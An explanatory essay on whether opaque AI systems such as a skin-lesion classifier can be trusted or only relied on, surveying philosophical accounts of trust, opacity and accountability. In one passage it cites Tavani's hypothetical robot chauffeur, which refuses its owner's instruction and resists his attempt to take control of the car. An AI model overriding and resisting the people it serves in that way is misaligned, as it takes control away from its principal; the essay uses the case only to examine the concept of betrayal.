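# Can opaque AI be trusted? The philosophical arguments and the case for trust based on outcomes

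## What trust, reliance and opacity mean

Many artificial intelligence systems, including those that read medical images, are neural networks, which are programs with a very large number of adjustable numbers that developers set by running the program on examples. Such a network can give accurate answers even when nobody, including its builders, can explain how it arrives at a particular one. Philosophers disagree about whether people can trust such a system. Some hold that trust requires understanding how the system works. Others reply that trust can rest on the demonstrated value of its results, which is called value-based trust. Still others think both sides are wrong to assume that a machine can be trusted at all.

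Suppose a dermatology clinic uses a classifier, a neural network that labels photographs of skin lesions "malignant" or "benign". It is more accurate than most doctors, and nobody can say how it reaches a given label. When it labels a patient's mole "benign", the doctor has to decide whether to send the patient home. Whether acting on the label would be trusting the classifier or only relying on it depends on what the two words mean. Philosophers have argued about this for some forty years, mostly with people in mind.

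### Reliance, trust and the betrayal test

Reliance is acting on the expectation that a person or thing will perform. People rely on chairs to hold them and on the weather not to turn freezing in an afternoon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* reports the philosopher Richard Holton's view that people rely on something happening when they plan around the supposition that it will, whatever doubts they have. A doctor who has misgivings about the classifier but sends the patient home because of its label is relying on it, while a doctor who cuts out every mole and sends it to the laboratory regardless of the label is not.

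Most philosophers treat trust as reliance plus something else. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, a survey of the field, Durán and Pozzi (2025) call this the "extra factor", a phrase they take from the philosopher Katherine Hawley. The best-known proposal is Annette Baier's, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). For Baier, trusting people means relying on their good will, rather than on their habits, their fear, or motives unrelated to oneself. For example, shoppers who learn that someone has poisoned food on the shelves may keep buying there because they have no other shop to go to. They may count on the new security guards to scare off poisoners, but they have stopped trusting.

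Baier also distinguishes trust from reliance by what happens when each fails. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down. Someone who trusts can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed".

Now suppose the mole was a melanoma. If a colleague had glanced carelessly at the photograph and said "benign", the doctor would have a grievance against the colleague. If the classifier made the same mistake, the doctor could be dismayed, stop using it, and be furious with the manufacturer if it had hidden bad test results. But a grievance against the classifier itself seems as misplaced as one against a shelf that gives way under a vase, an example of Hawley's that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* repeats. By Baier's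 test, then, the doctor seems to rely on the classifier without trusting it.

Later writers made Baier's test cruder. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that most of the literature dropped her words "or at least let down" and treated every breach of trust as a betrayal. But a goalkeeper who trusts a defender to cover the near post, or a climber who trusts a partner to hold the rope, would feel let down if the other person failed, and it would be odd to call the failure a betrayal. Betrayal requires loyalty, so an author who misses a journal's deadline only lets the editor down, while one who writes the promised paper and sends it to a rival journal betrays the editor. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* also counts trust in experts among the cases without a risk of betrayal, and this is the kind of trust patients and doctors mostly deal with. The fair question about the classifier is therefore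 whether it can let a doctor down. That is a lower bar than betrayal, but it still requires that there was something the classifier ought to have done.

In *Disappointed Yet Unbetrayed*, Hinchman complicates the test by arguing that people can do exactly what someone trusted them to do and still betray that trust, for instance if they do it only because someone forced them. It is hard to find a parallel with the classifier, because a correct label gives the doctor everything the doctor was relying on it for.

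There is a further limit. A readiness to feel betrayed may be a sign that someone trusts, but people also swear at printers, and the feeling alone does not settle whether it fits its object. For that one needs an account of what the extra factor is. (A minority would not put the matter this way at all: Joshua Kelsall (2024) denies that trust is a form of reliance.)

### Who trusts whom to do what

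Baier analyses trust as a three-place relation in which A trusts B with some valued thing C. Others write that A trusts B to do C, which means much the same. For example, patients trust a doctor to prescribe medicine but not to repair a car. In the clinic, A is the doctor, B is the classifier, and C is the job of telling malignant from benign lesions in photographs like those the developers used to build the classifier. Trust in the classifier for that job would not extend to diagnosing rashes or choosing treatment. The question "Can we trust AI?" cannot be answered until someone specifies what the AI is being trusted to do.

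Some philosophers doubt that the three-place form is the basic one. Paul Faulkner argues that an infant trusts its mother without any task in mind. Jacopo Domenicucci and Holton compare trust with love, which nobody analyses as loving someone for a particular job. These are good objections when applied to trust in mothers and friends, but they hardly apply to trust in a device with one function.

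Entrusting something to someone also means leaving them some room to judge how to look after it. That room has limits, and Baier's babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has overstepped them, however kind the intention. But someone who leaves no room at all is not trusting. If a woman lends her car to a friend on condition that he drive straight home, then secretly follows him the whole way, she no longer trusts him. If she instead bought extra insurance before lending it, she could still leave him to drive. A clinic that has a second dermatologist reread every photograph is more like the woman who follows her friend, and some accounts of trust treat giving up this kind of checking as the extra factor itself.

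Trust is an attitude of the person who trusts, while trustworthiness is the property or set of properties that makes trust in a person or thing well placed. Either can exist without the other. Durán and Pozzi cite Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over twenty years without any medical qualification, and whose patients very likely trusted her. Prejudice can also make people refuse to trust someone who deserves it.

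Warranted trust is trust that rests on good evidence that the trusted party will do its part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "warranted" more broadly, to cover trust that rests on good evidence, trust in someone who is in fact trustworthy, and trust that is merely possible in the circumstances. The narrow sense is the useful one here because a clinic has to rely on evidence. In this sense, warranted trust can still be mistaken. For example, a classifier might pass every sensible test and then start giving wrong labels when the hospital buys new cameras. For the first week, the doctors who act on those labels still have good evidence that the classifier works. Trust can also be well placed without being warranted, as when a doctor trusts an excellent classifier that nobody has tested properly and is right by luck.

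### Three families of accounts

On affective accounts, the extra factor is an emotional attitude toward the other person's goodwill. Baier holds a view of this kind, as did Karen Jones in her early work. For Jones, to trust people is to be optimistic about their goodwill and to expect that knowing someone is counting on them will motivate them. One can have this optimism without a settled belief that they will do what they are trusted to do.

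In normative accounts, trust is reliance plus a belief about what the other party *ought* to do. For Hawley, to trust people to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it, and to rely on them to meet it, whatever their motive. If a colleague always brings too much lunch and someone else eats the leftovers, that person only relies on the colleague. If the two have agreed to eat together, the colleague has a commitment and should apologize for not bringing lunch.

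Rational choice accounts treat trust as a judgement about expected performance. A trusts B to do something when B is likely enough to do it that relying on B is worth the risk. Russell Hardin starts from this kind of calculation but also considers motives. He thinks people are trustworthy when they treat the truster's interests as part of their own, usually because they want the relationship to continue. He calls this encapsulated interest.

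All three accounts face counterexamples. A confidence trickster relies on the victim's good will without trusting the victim, so relying on good will is not enough for trust. It may not be necessary either, since people trust strangers without knowing how those strangers feel about them. Jones gave up the theory after concluding that a notion of good will broad enough to cover such cases would mean only "some positive motive". Against Hawley, Andrew Kirton describes an enlisted sailor in the water after a shipwreck who trusted the rescuers to *ignore* their duty to save officers first, and who felt betrayed when they followed it. Pure rational choice accounts fail to distinguish trust from reliance. Hardin does distinguish them, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that his account would make an employer trustworthy even if he treats the women on his staff well only to keep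 them around to fantasise about. The women can rely on him, but they would not call him trustworthy if they knew his motive.

Whether the doctor trusts the classifier depends on the theory of trust. If trust is a judgement about expected performance, a doctor who has read the test results and acts on the label already trusts the classifier. If trust requires a commitment, the doctor must ask who has made one, and the manufacturer is a better candidate than the network. If trust requires goodwill, the classifier seems to be ruled out. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about the classifier and still disagree about whether the doctor trusts it. Their dispute is partly about the meaning of a word, but it also bears on whether a doctor or patient may demand an apology and an answer from someone after a mistake, or only a better machine.

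### What it is for a system to be opaque

A system is opaque when people cannot survey or understand the steps it takes from input to output. The standard philosophical definition predates the current wave of AI and comes from work on scientific simulations. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines a process as *epistemically opaque* to an agent X at a time t if, at t, X does not know some epistemically relevant element of the process. The process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the epistemically relevant elements. "Epistemically relevant" means, roughly, relevant to whether X is justified in believing the result.

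So a process is opaque to a particular person at a particular time, and not knowing one relevant element is enough to make it so. Humphreys says that which elements are relevant depends on the kind of process, and notes that one reader of a mathematical proof may need a step that another finds too trivial to count. If the contribution of every number in the classifier's network bears on whether its label should be believed, then no human being will ever know all the relevant elements. If only a few things bear on it, such as which parts of the photograph the label depends on, a doctor with the right tools might come to know them. Someone who thinks that a measured error rate is all the justification a label needs will count hardly any of the internal steps as relevant. On that view the classifier is barely opaque in Humphreys's sense, however little anyone understands it. Much of the later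 argument over opaque AI is about which elements are relevant. Humphreys points out that philosophers of science have long asked a similar question about instruments, namely whether users need to know what happens inside an instrument before they can know that it displays something real.

Humphreys argues that simulations are opaque because their computations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand. Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), thinks the obstacle is size rather than speed. Even the simplest sum on a modern computer runs too fast to follow, yet anyone with the code and the logs can check it afterwards. Checking a big enough program line by line would take longer than a lifetime, and someone who finished might still not understand how all the steps work together. Humphreys's view is close to hers on this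 last point. He quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer record of every molecule in a glass of water and asked how anyone would find turbulence or temperature in it.

Creel proposes distinguishing three forms of transparency, and the classifier shows why they need separate names.

*Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn an input into an output. A machine learning system has at least two algorithms, the one that guides the training and the one that results from it. The classifier's developers know the training algorithm because they chose it. They do not know the learned one, in the sense that nobody can write down the rule by which it labels some arrangements of colour and border "malignant" and others "benign". When people call a network a black box, they usually mean that its learned algorithm is unknown in this sense.

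*Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. If the classifier's network were small enough, an engineer who had all the numbers could follow one photograph through the layers and predict the label, and so would know in a limited sense how the code works. But the trace would not show how much each of thousands of tiny units contributed. A map of the parts makes an ordinary program intelligible, but it helps little when the parts are so small and numerous. Structural knowledge also helps people catch ordinary bugs. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, ran the same model through two standard software packages, compared the results and found coding errors that their field had not known about. A routine that resizes skin photographs before they reach the network could contain a similar undetected fault.

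*Run transparency* is knowledge of the program as it ran on a particular occasion, with the actual hardware and data. Creel gives an example in which Google researchers generated pictures of what an object-recognition network responded to under each label. The pictures for "dumbbell" had arms attached, most likely because the training photographs had seldom shown a dumbbell without someone lifting it. Similarly, if the doctors who supplied the lesion photographs had drawn an ink ring around any mole that already worried them, the label could depend on the ink. Someone who studied only the algorithm and the code could miss this, though it might be quick to spot in the photographs.

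Creel argues that a system can have any one of these forms of transparency without the others, and that one may be enough for a given purpose. The technique LIME, for instance, explains a single prediction by fitting a much simpler model to the network's behaviour around that case. For a diagnosis of flu, it might list the few symptoms that counted most. The network never produced this list, and it would be of limited use to the engineers who maintain the network. Creel still counts it as a gain in functional transparency, because a doctor can see what mattered to this output. *Explainability* is the extent to which people can get a correct and usable account of why a system produced an output. Cases like this show that it can increase while most of the network stays as opaque as before. Durán and Pozzi remark that writers tend to treat opacity as all or nothing and transparency as a matter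 of degree, which makes it awkward to define one as the absence of the other.

### Opaque to whom?

Greif notes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that people use "opacity" sometimes for a property of an AI system and sometimes for the situation of the humans who face it. Humphreys's definition is of the second kind because it defines opacity relative to an agent, so whether a system is opaque varies among the people in and around the clinic.

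The classifier is opaque to the doctor who uses it, and would be even if its makers understood it perfectly. The manufacturer may keep the code secret, or the doctor may not be able to read code. Creel reasonably sets both causes aside, because they are not specific to complex computation and disclosure or training would largely fix them. Opacity to the user is common in hospitals. A doctor who orders a blood test may have forgotten the chemistry behind it, though someone at the laboratory still understands it.

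A system can also be opaque to its developers. Large scientific programs are built up piece by piece over time, and climate models are full of kludges, local fixes that work but have no principled basis. The people who maintain a model may therefore be unable to say what a given piece contributes to the whole. An engineer who inherits the clinic's image-processing code from a team that has left has the same problem. The engineer's ignorance may be hard to overcome, but another person might have the missing knowledge or be able to recover it with enough time.

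The classifier in the example is stipulated to be opaque to everyone, so there is no expert to ask. The network contains all the information that determines the label, but not in the form of reasons that even a skilled human could understand. Still, the claim that nobody can explain the label now is weaker than the claim that nobody ever could. Humphreys's plain definition of opacity is relative to a time, so a system that is opaque today might not be after someone invents a new tool. His definition of essential opacity rules out that change, given the kind of creatures humans are. An argument that needs the stronger claim about neural networks has to defend it, because present ignorance isn't enough to establish it.

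### Two questions that often run together

People who say that nobody can trust a black box may be worried that a classifier, as a machine, is something people can only rely on, not trust. They may instead be worried about opacity, and think that people can't trust something without knowing how it works.

Whether something is opaque is a separate question from whether people can trust it or only rely on it. Any doctor can learn exactly how a thermometer works, yet a philosopher who thinks trust requires good will would say that doctors merely rely on it. A dermatologist with thirty years' practice may pick out melanomas at a glance and be unable to say how. Her colleagues may know as little about how she reaches a diagnosis as they know about how a classifier does, but they can plainly still trust her. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) argues that AI systems have no motives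 and cannot bear obligations. This argument would apply equally to a classifier whose every step a doctor could follow. A reader could therefore accept Hatherley's conclusion and not mind opacity, or think that opacity rules out trust and have no objection to trusting a transparent machine.

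## The argument that machines lack what trust requires

In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission published *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, and "trustworthy AI" soon became a standard phrase among governments, companies and universities. Many philosophers think the phrase makes no sense. According to *Caveat usor* (2023), they object that trust is a relationship between people, so speaking of trust in anything else is a kind of category mistake. (Asking what the number seven weighs is a category mistake, because numbers don't have weight.) *Keep Trusting* notes that one of these critics, Thomas Metzinger, was a member of the expert group.

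The argument runs as follows:

1. To trust someone to do something is to rely on them and also to credit them with goodwill, with a commitment to do it, or with being answerable if they fail.
2. It makes sense to credit something with these only if it is the kind of thing that can have them.
3. An AI system has no goodwill, makes no commitments and cannot answer for its failures.
4. So people can rely on an AI system, but it is always a mistake to trust it.

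The argument can show only that trusting AI systems is a mistake, not that it is impossible, because some people plainly do feel trust in them. Al, in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, lists this fact among the replies open to defenders of AI trust. But the argument is about whether trust is a fitting attitude toward AI, and people can have attitudes that don't fit their objects, as when someone falls in love with a statue.

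None of the four steps involves opacity, so the argument applies to transparent machines too. Hardin, whom Hatherley quotes, said he would not trust "a fully programmed automaton" in the usual sense, even one programmed to discover and serve his interests, though he might rely on it heavily. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson writes in *AI & Global Governance* (2018) that human brains are far more inscrutable than any system people deliberately build and maintain. On her view, nobody needs to trust an AI system, because its makers can measure how likely it is to do its task.

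### Brendan and the burglar

Hatherley uses two cases to support the claim that trust is more than reliance. Stan, a thief, has watched Jane, a wealthy homeowner, leave at nine and come back at seven every Monday for a month, and he plans to break in next Monday. Brendan has a painful chronic illness that his GP, Dr Smith, has managed for fifteen years. When the pain gets much worse, he makes an appointment, confident that she can help. Both men rely on someone, but only Brendan trusts the person he relies on.

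Hatherley argues that Brendan's case has two things Stan's lacks. Brendan can suppose that Dr Smith is concerned for him, whereas what Jane does on Mondays has nothing to do with Stan. Dr Smith also has an obligation to treat Brendan, and would deserve blame if she neglected it. In Hatherley's view, AI systems have no motives. If one missed a diagnosis and the patient died, people would look for someone to blame among the designers, the supervising doctor and the hospital. Hatherley concludes that people can be confident in an AI system without trusting it, just as they can be supremely confident that the sun will rise without trusting the sun.

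The two cases show that reliance is not enough for trust. They show less clearly what is missing, because they differ from ordinary trust in so many ways. Jane doesn't know that Stan exists, and would call the police if she did. Nobody offered him her Monday habits as something to count on, and nobody offered anyone the sunrise. The skin classifier is unlike Dr Smith, but it is also unlike Jane and the sun, because a manufacturer offered it to the clinic for exactly the purpose the clinic uses it for.

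Hatherley's larger worry is that patients like Brendan could end up relying on a machine where they used to trust a person. As long as an AI system is one more instrument, like a stethoscope, patients go on trusting the doctor who interprets it. But Hatherley argues that if a system becomes better than doctors at diagnosis, prognosis and choosing treatments, doctors will have an obligation to defer to it, and patients will then rely on the system instead. This seems right about one part of Dr Smith's job. If she always accepts the system's diagnosis, Brendan can no longer trust her to work out what is wrong with him. But he can still trust her to choose a good system, to notice when his case is unlike the ones it was tested on, and to tell him the truth about the result.

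### From "trustworthy" to "reliable"

Mark Ryan, a philosopher of technology, tests AI against all three families of accounts of trust. His paper *In AI We Trust* (2020) divides A's trust in B to do X into five components: A is confident that B will do X, believes B is competent to do it, is vulnerable to what B does, may feel betrayed if B fails, and thinks B has a certain kind of motive. A passenger in a self-driving car can be confident in the car's software, believe it is competent, and be very vulnerable to it, but Ryan thinks AI fails on betrayal and motive.

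On affective accounts, B has to be moved by the fact that A is counting on B. Ryan allows that programmers may give a machine motivational states, but argues that a machine that feels nothing cannot care about anyone, however well it imitates caring. On normative accounts, B has to understand what A expects, be free to refuse if the task is wrong, and be a suitable target of blame. Ryan imagines a friend asking you to keep a secret, which is that they are holding a kidnapped politician in their basement. Telling the police would breach the friend's trust, but it would be right. The skin classifier cannot refuse a task on such grounds, because it cannot consider whether to do it.

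AI does meet the conditions of rational choice accounts, which require only that the trusted party be likely enough to perform. Ryan responds that these are accounts of reliance, which their defenders have misnamed trust. The supporting argument comes from the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who holds that placing trust is different from forecasting. Competent people with the same evidence should reach the same judgement of how reliable something is, but nobody expects them to agree on whom to trust. People also negotiate amnesties and peace treaties with those who have broken faith before, even though a forecast based on past conduct would give them reason not to.

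That is a good reason to keep separate words for the two things. But it also suggests that a hospital has little use for trust when it chooses a classifier, because it wants a judgement that competent people with the same test results would agree on. If O'Neill and Ryan are right, the hospital can stop talking about trust in the classifier without losing anything it needs for the decision. Ryan more or less recommends this, arguing that the term "trustworthy AI" should be replaced with "reliable AI" or dropped, and that people should ask instead whether the organisations that build and use the systems are trustworthy.

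The recommendation has not ended the argument. Ferrario (2025), who has defended a form of trust in AI, called it "somewhat disheartening" that philosophers were still discussing trust and reliance at the end of that year. Sceptics have also extended their case to the systems behind chatbots. In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) argues that these systems do not meet the conditions for being a trustworthy source of information.

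### What the betrayal test can settle

Ryan relies largely on examples to argue that machines cannot betray anyone, such as a computer that won't start, a lift that is out of order, and a dog that tears up the couch when left alone at home. People do not typically feel betrayed in such cases, and Ryan says they can justly feel only disappointment.

"Typically" and "justly" mean different things, as a harder example shows. The philosopher Herman Tavani imagines that his self-driving car has a robot chauffeur called Johnny-Bot. His wife needs to get to hospital, so he tells the robot to drive through a red light. It refuses, and it resists when he tries to take control of the car. Tavani says he felt let down by the robot, but that it would be unfair to accuse it of betrayal, since its programming left it no alternative. Ryan says that Tavani had misplaced his trust.

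Both assess the feeling by asking what sort of thing the robot is, particularly whether it could have acted otherwise and whether it is responsible for what it did. The argument's third step is supposed to settle those questions. Feeling betrayed by a car will seem absurd to someone who already believes that only responsible agents can betray, but it need not seem absurd to anyone else, and pointing to the absurdity will not persuade them. The betrayal test can show what people already think trust involves, but it gives no independent evidence that they are right.

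A similar difficulty affects appeals to ordinary speech. Some defenders of AI trust point out that people talk of trusting bridges, cars and health systems, and that the meaning of a word is its use. Hatherley (2023), in the doctoral thesis *Data over dialogue*, replies that a common usage can be a common error. People often say they are jealous of a friend's new car when they mean envious. Envy is wanting what someone else has, while jealousy is fearing that someone will take what one already has. The reply is fair, but it creates a problem for Hatherley, because the case of Stan and Jane also depends on what it sounds appropriate to say. Ordinary speakers who can be wrong in saying they trust a bridge can also be wrong in denying that a burglar trusts his victim.

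Hatherley also appeals to prototype theory, which says that people decide whether something falls under a concept by how closely it resembles the central examples. Linda Coleman and Paul Kay found this pattern in a study of the concept of lying. Deceiving a spouse to hide an affair is a central case of lying, while deceiving a spouse to keep a birthday party secret is a marginal one. The central examples of trust are between friends, partners and colleagues, and Hatherley thinks that trust in medical AI has too little in common with them to count as trust. But resemblance comes in degrees, whereas a category mistake is all or nothing. If the concept of trust has blurred edges, then trusting a classifier may be a poor example of trust rather than a category mistake, and how poor depends on which features of the central examples matter most.

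Al notes that people trust institutions and animals, and asks why AI systems should be different. A hospital has no feelings, so if trust required felt goodwill, people could trust its staff but not the hospital itself. Yet a hospital can make a commitment, apologise for breaking it and pay damages. A dog may be very fond of its owner but cannot promise anything. An account of trust based on feeling and one based on answerability therefore give different verdicts on both hospitals and dogs. Both accounts rule out trust in the skin classifier, which has no feelings and cannot answer for anything. The sceptics' verdict on the classifier is therefore more secure than any one of the theories they use to reach it.

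### Agents with goals and rules

The verdict is less secure for other kinds of AI. Ryan confined the argument to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks, and called anything more general speculative. Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, wrote that hardly anyone thought present-day AI capable of wanting to help people, and that it could not trust a human in any interesting sense. The second point matters on a theory they discuss, which treats trust as a feedback loop in which being trusted makes a person readier to trust in return. These are claims about the machines of the time. Developers now build agents, AI systems that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and they train some of them to follow written rules of conduct, such as being honest with users.

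If a system meets an obstacle and finds another route to the same result, describing it as pursuing a goal is natural and helps people predict what it will do next. Hatherley's 2020 claim that medical AI lacks motivation entirely is hard to maintain for such a system. But a system can have a goal without having the goodwill that Baier and Jones thought trust requires.

Ryan would say that an agent's goals do not amount to goodwill, because the agent feels nothing. Whether agents feel anything is disputed, and analysing the word "trust" will not settle it. If goodwill does not require feeling, an agent that reliably gave weight to its users' interests would have something very like it. Hardin would still refuse to trust the agent, apparently because someone had programmed the concern into it. That is not obviously a good reason, since we would not call a doctor's kindness fake just because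 her parents taught it to her.

The rules of conduct raise the separate question of whose commitment they express. In an example from Hatherley's thesis, a carpenter builds a dining table to impress the family, but it does not follow that the table intends to impress anyone. Similarly, the rules a company writes for its AI system seem to express the company's commitments, not the system's. The comparison is weaker for an agent than for a classifier, because the rules can be part of how an agent determines what to do, and a table has no such process. Still, an agent can act in line with a rule without having undertaken to follow it.

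Suppose an agent breaks one of its rules and a patient is harmed. The agent can produce an explanation and an apology, and its developers can retrain it. But Bryson points out that legal deterrence works on people because they suffer when they lose their liberty, property or standing, and that nobody knows how to build an AI system that such losses would deter as they deter a human. A patient who wants compensation, or wants someone to face consequences, has to go to the company. So goals and written rules weaken the claim that AI systems have no motives, but they weaken the claim that AI systems cannot answer for what they do much less. The skin classifier has no goals and follows no rules of conduct, so both claims apply to it as before.

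### Should people trust AI, even if they can?

Durán and Pozzi distinguish the claim that people cannot trust AI from the claim that they should not. The second could be true even if the argument for the first fails. Bryson makes both claims, and argues for the first on the grounds that trust is a relationship between peers and the only peers of AI are other software techniques. This is unconvincing, since a patient is hardly the doctor's peer in knowledge or power, and that inequality is a large part of why trust matters in medicine.

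Bryson's warning about liability is a better argument. If people come to see an AI system as a responsible party, the company that made it can blame the system's "autonomy" when something goes wrong. Bryson says that an AI system with legal personhood would be "the ultimate shell company", a firm that exists on paper so that its owners can avoid their obligations. Bryson proposes regulating software like other manufactured products. Companies would record who wrote and changed the code, and which data and software libraries they used. They would test the system before release and monitor it afterwards, and they would be liable for damage unless they could prove that they had taken this care. Bryson argues that driverless cars show this is feasible, because within a week of each fatal crash the public knew what the car had perceived and why it acted as it did. Similar records for the skin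 classifier would show which photograph went in, which version was running and who had tested it. They would not explain why the network labelled a melanoma "benign", but a court may not need that explanation to decide who should pay.

Some philosophers doubt that there is always a person to blame for what a machine does. Andreas Matthias argued that nobody has enough control over a learning machine to take responsibility for its actions. Ryan answers that companies in every industry are responsible for making sure their products do no harm, and that it would be absurd for a carmaker to deny responsibility for a crash on the grounds that the car made its own decision. In the 2023 thesis, Hatherley adds that doctors may use AI systems as "moral buffers", which make their own part in a decision harder to see. Patients who think nobody is accountable will then be less willing to trust their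 doctors.

It is less clear how much of this depends on the word "trust". Legal personhood for AI would protect companies, and a strict liability law would bind them, whether people called AI trustworthy or merely reliable. Deroy's main concern about the phrase "trustworthy AI" is that it encourages people to treat AI as more than a tool. Deroy also suggests that constant use of the phrase might be enough to persuade people, because a sentence becomes easier to process, and so more likely to seem true, each time they see it. But the research on repetition is about sentences in general, and does not show that anyone excuses a manufacturer because of the word "trustworthy". The word might even make companies easier to hold responsible, since a company that advertises a trustworthy product has made a promise that customers can cite against it.

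Matthew DeCamp and Jon Tilburt fear that promoting trust in AI "could erode a deeper, moral sense of trust." As Durán and Pozzi report their argument, people who call an AI system trustworthy because it is accurate may come to think less of doctors who are not as accurate, forgetting that patients also trust doctors for their motives and conduct. Testing this prediction would require comparing patients' attitudes toward their doctors before and after such systems arrive.

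The remaining warning concerns what might happen if engineers succeeded in giving machines something like goodwill. Nicholas George Carroll's *Artificial Goodwill and Human Vulnerability*, as summarised in OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, argues for building merely reliable AI instead, to limit how vulnerable people become. Trusting someone gives them an opportunity to do harm. A patient who believes that a chatbot cares about her may tell it more than she should and check its advice less. In *Emotional Cues and Misplaced Trust in Artificial Agents*, Masotti explains how this could happen without any real goodwill. Displays of certain emotions reliably indicate trustworthiness in humans, so people have learned to read them that way, and they do the same when a system designed for social interaction displays those emotions. The warning applies to systems that talk to patients, but it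 has little bearing on a classifier that outputs only "malignant" or "benign".

### Misplaced trust and misplaced reliance

If the sceptics are right about the concept of trust, and the clinic replaces "trustworthy" with "reliable" in all its documents, the staff will have learned that saying they trusted the classifier implied that it could owe them something. A patient whose melanoma was missed will know to demand an apology from the clinic or the manufacturer. Rathkopf and Heinrichs find this kind of confusion about what is being trusted in the European guidelines, which do not settle whether it is the technology or the people and institutions around it. They compare this to assuming that trusting a prison system is the same as trusting a prisoner.

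But a doctor with a photograph of a mole and an AI's label saying "benign" still has to decide whether to send the patient home. Testing can show how often the label is wrong and for which patients, but an account of trust can't.

Starke and Ienca take a position between the sceptics and the advocates that is closer to this practical problem. They use a modest working definition, on which users trust a medical AI system when they assess it and then leave some medical question to its discretion. They then ask how trust and distrust go wrong. A system may or may not be trustworthy, a user may trust or distrust it, and the user's reasons may be good or bad. Only two of these eight combinations are appropriate, trusting a trustworthy system for good reasons and distrusting an untrustworthy one for good reasons.

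Some of the other six do no immediate harm. A patient might trust an excellent system merely because it is convenient. He gets good advice, but the same habit will lead him to trust a bad system next time. Another user might trust a dangerous system because one of its recommendations happened to match the clinical guidelines. The reasons for distrust matter too. A patient from an ethnic minority has good grounds to distrust a system trained only on data from other populations. Someone who distrusts the same system because he thinks the head of the company belongs to a secret cabal has reached the right conclusion by luck.

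A sceptic could replace "trust" with "reliance" in nearly all of this without changing the advice, but the substitution fails for one of Starke and Ienca's comparisons. A patient who distrusts a competent doctor because she is Black wrongs her, and may also miss out on good treatment. If he distrusts a good classifier because he is prejudiced against the people who made it, he may miss out on a correct diagnosis, but he has not wronged the classifier.

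## Accounts of trust that can apply to machines

Several philosophers agree that current machines have no goodwill but still think people can trust them. They look for a different condition that turns reliance into trust, one that a machine can meet without a mind like ours.

In 2010, Mariarosaria Taddeo was studying "e-trust", meaning trust in digital settings, including the trust that one software agent places in another. According to Ferrario and Loi's *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Taddeo linked this kind of trust to supervision, since an agent that can depend on another to do a task saves the effort of supervising it.

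In the same year, Nickel, Franssen and Kroes asked whether the idea of trustworthy technology makes sense. Durán and Pozzi quote their view that any usable version "would have to depart significantly" from the idea of a trustworthy person. Nickel and his co-authors argued that rational choice accounts, which treat trust as a forecast of performance, are inadequate because they cannot explain why people rightly blame someone who fails them through malice or negligence. So anyone who defends trust in machines needs an account that requires more than a forecast but does not require the machine to be a person.

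Mark Coeckelbergh suggested in 2012 that people can have "virtual trust" in robots. According to *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023), this trust depends on the robot appearing trustworthy. That may well describe how people respond to a robot with a face and a friendly voice, but it is little help to a doctor deciding whether to act on a label, since a dangerous system can also appear trustworthy.

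### Trust as no longer checking

Suppose the dermatologist in the clinic spends her first months with the skin classifier checking its labels. She diagnoses each mole herself before looking at the label, and when the two differ she sends a sample to the laboratory. The labels prove accurate, and after a while she stops making her own diagnosis first.

According to Andrea Ferrario, Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò, she starts to trust the classifier at this point. Their definition, quoted in Viehoff's *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (2023), is that X trusts Y when X is willing to rely on Y to do something in pursuit of a goal, and plans to do so without seeking or processing more information about whether Y can achieve it. They call this *simple trust*, and it requires no opinion about whether the classifier is trustworthy. *Reflective trust* is the belief that a system is trustworthy, which someone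 can hold while still checking everything. *Paradigmatic trust* combines that belief with relying on the system without monitoring it.

Ferrario and Loi illustrate the differences with four doctors. One has used a system many times, knows its patterns of error and has discussed its design with the engineers, so she no longer checks it. She has paradigmatic trust. A careful colleague also thinks the system is good but keeps checking for obvious mistakes, so he has only reflective trust. An enthusiast stops checking because other doctors praised the system or because it is pleasant to use. The last doctor started work a few days ago and has no opinion yet, so she sensibly checks everything.

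Paradigmatic trust is well founded only if the doctor's belief is justified, the system's reliability caused the belief, and the belief is her reason for checking less. The last condition rules out a doctor who has the right belief from reading excellent test results in a journal, but who would check the system if her job gave her the chance.

The main objection is that simple trust is just reliance. Durán and Pozzi ask why relying on something should involve monitoring it. People rely on a light bulb for years without testing it, and nobody thinks this is more than reliance. Ryan classifies such accounts as accounts of reliance. The definition also gives strange results for people. Viehoff points out that it implies Kant's neighbours trusted him as soon as they stopped wondering whether his walk was on time, though he owed them nothing. Viehoff also cites cases from the philosopher Emma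 Gordon in which someone seems to trust a person while monitoring them, which the definition would not count as trust.

The best reply is that giving up checking changes a person's situation enough to deserve its own name. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* develops this reply furthest. For Nguyen, to trust X to do P is to have an attitude of not questioning that X will do P, which consists of a disposition to accept this immediately and a further disposition to deflect questions about it. Nguyen models this on Richard Holton's analysis of a resolution as an intention plus a second intention not to let anything deflect the first. Someone who has resolved to run every morning does not reconsider whenever it rains. People cannot reconsider everything all the time, and Nguyen thinks trust, like a resolution, lets them treat some things as settled. Strong enough evidence can still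 lead them to question those things.

Beginners on a climbing wall may know that modern ropes don't break in ordinary use, yet still think of nothing but the rope while hanging from it. In Nguyen's terms, they rely on the rope but do not yet trust it. One training method has them climb a little above their last anchor and jump off repeatedly, until falling bores them and they can think about the climb.

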